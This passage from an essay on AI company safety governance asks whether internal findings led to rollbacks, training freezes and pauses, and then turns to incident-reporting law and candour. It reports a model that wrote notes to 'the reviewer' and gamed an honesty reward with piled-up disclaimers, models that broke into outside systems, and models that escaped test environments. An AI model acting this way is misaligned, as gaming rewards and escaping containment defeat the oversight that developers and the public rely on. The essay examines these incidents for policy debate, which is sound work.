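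A company that stops only when it is certain will stop too late. In the earlier invented example, 36% of the models that failed the trial were safe. Managers should therefore expect some stops to be unnecessary, and they could show that they accept this by thanking the people who called them. If everyone has the authority to stop and nobody has used it for a year, the company probably needs to find out why.

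### What findings changed in 2026

These arrangements matter only if findings can change what a company does. Anthropic described one case in which they did. In February 2026, while it was training Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that did not mention one. It had also learned to win a reward for honesty by piling up disclaimers. In response, Anthropic discarded three days of training, which was a small loss, changed the tasks that had produced this behaviour and continued from an earlier version.

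The month-long freeze on training environments in April was more disruptive. Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new review before use. In a separate effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams also paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

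The rollback and the freeze are better evidence of inquiry than anything a company could write about its culture. But Anthropic chose to disclose them, and outsiders do not know how many other worrying findings led to no action. Neither action solved the whole problem, since the company still missed flawed environments and its models still broke into outside systems.

The third case, the delay of the next model, is harder to interpret. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so it postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial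 because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The company's other research continues in the meantime. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research. If the company kept up this wait as AI took over more of the work, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used one of the group's models to estimate that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

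Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because a delay may be expensive for Anthropic and still make little difference to the world. The expense matters more for judging whether the company's assessments are genuine inquiries. The delay suggests that somebody compared Anthropic's protections with a standard and found them inadequate. But outsiders can't see the comparison, so they can't tell how firm the standard is. They will learn more in January, especially if the protections still fall short and the computers are ready.

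OpenAI has taken comparable steps. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. On 20 September, after a model had again escaped a test environment, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (SnipVote, 2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. Two pauses within weeks show that findings could interrupt OpenAI's most valuable work, but also suggest that the first round of repairs was not enough.

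OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. This requirement would give companies regular occasions to stop. But teams would also need the documentation in order to proceed, so it could become an enabling device. OpenAI could reduce this danger by publishing how often its reviewers reject such documentation.

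Google DeepMind does not seem to have described a comparable interruption. Its further evaluations of the updated Deep Think mode only confirmed the decision to launch. The company may have stopped other work without announcing it, or it may have found no reason to stop.

### Law and candour

Companies disclosed most of these actions voluntarily, and a less open company could have kept them secret. This is the strongest reason for legal duties backed by fines. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report on a serious incident must include the root cause and the chain of events. Kodama and Chen add that the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, deliver a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for at least five years. Later investigators can then search these records.

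However, the same duties may make authors more guarded. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can break California's law, and a lawyer will find it easier to defend "low" than "2%". In a lawsuit, a frank internal message about a weak safeguard could become evidence that the company knew of the danger. The biology specialist might then raise her doubts by phone rather than in her chapter.

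The sociologist Lauren Edelman described another way law can encourage ritual. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not define compliance precisely. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) showed that American employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and procedures that demonstrated attention to the law, whether or not they changed who got hired. Edelman and colleagues (2011) later examined about a thousand federal court decisions and found that employers had helped define what obeying the law meant, because judges had increasingly accepted such procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

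A regulator with few AI specialists could make the same mistake, particularly in California, where companies write the frameworks that the state enforces. But some formal structures do have an effect. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces and found that making particular people responsible for diversity did more to increase the share of women and Black people in management than training did. A law that requires a named person to act on findings may therefore achieve more than one that requires another chapter.

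Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with AI regulations. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument and agrees. The argument is strong, because if a compliant report protected a company from lawsuits, the report would be valuable to the company whether or not it was true. Honest disclosure may also cost less than lawyers fear. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits (Kachalia et al., 2010). This was a single health system, however, and other changes may have contributed.

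Ted Baker, who chairs England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), proposes separating learning from punishment. In the HSSIB article, he argues that organisations that expect penalties for bad data manage the data and perform for the people checking. He would let hospitals examine early warning signs in a protected setting without immediate sanctions, and use formal accountability for more serious signs.

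An AI regulator could do the same with odd test results and near misses, while still punishing companies that hide serious incidents or knowingly publish false claims. A company might, however, put damaging facts into the protected channel to keep them out of court. Aviation partly avoids this by protecting the report without making the facts secret, so investigators can still establish them from other evidence. A time limit like the ten days for pilots would also give companies a reason to examine odd results quickly.
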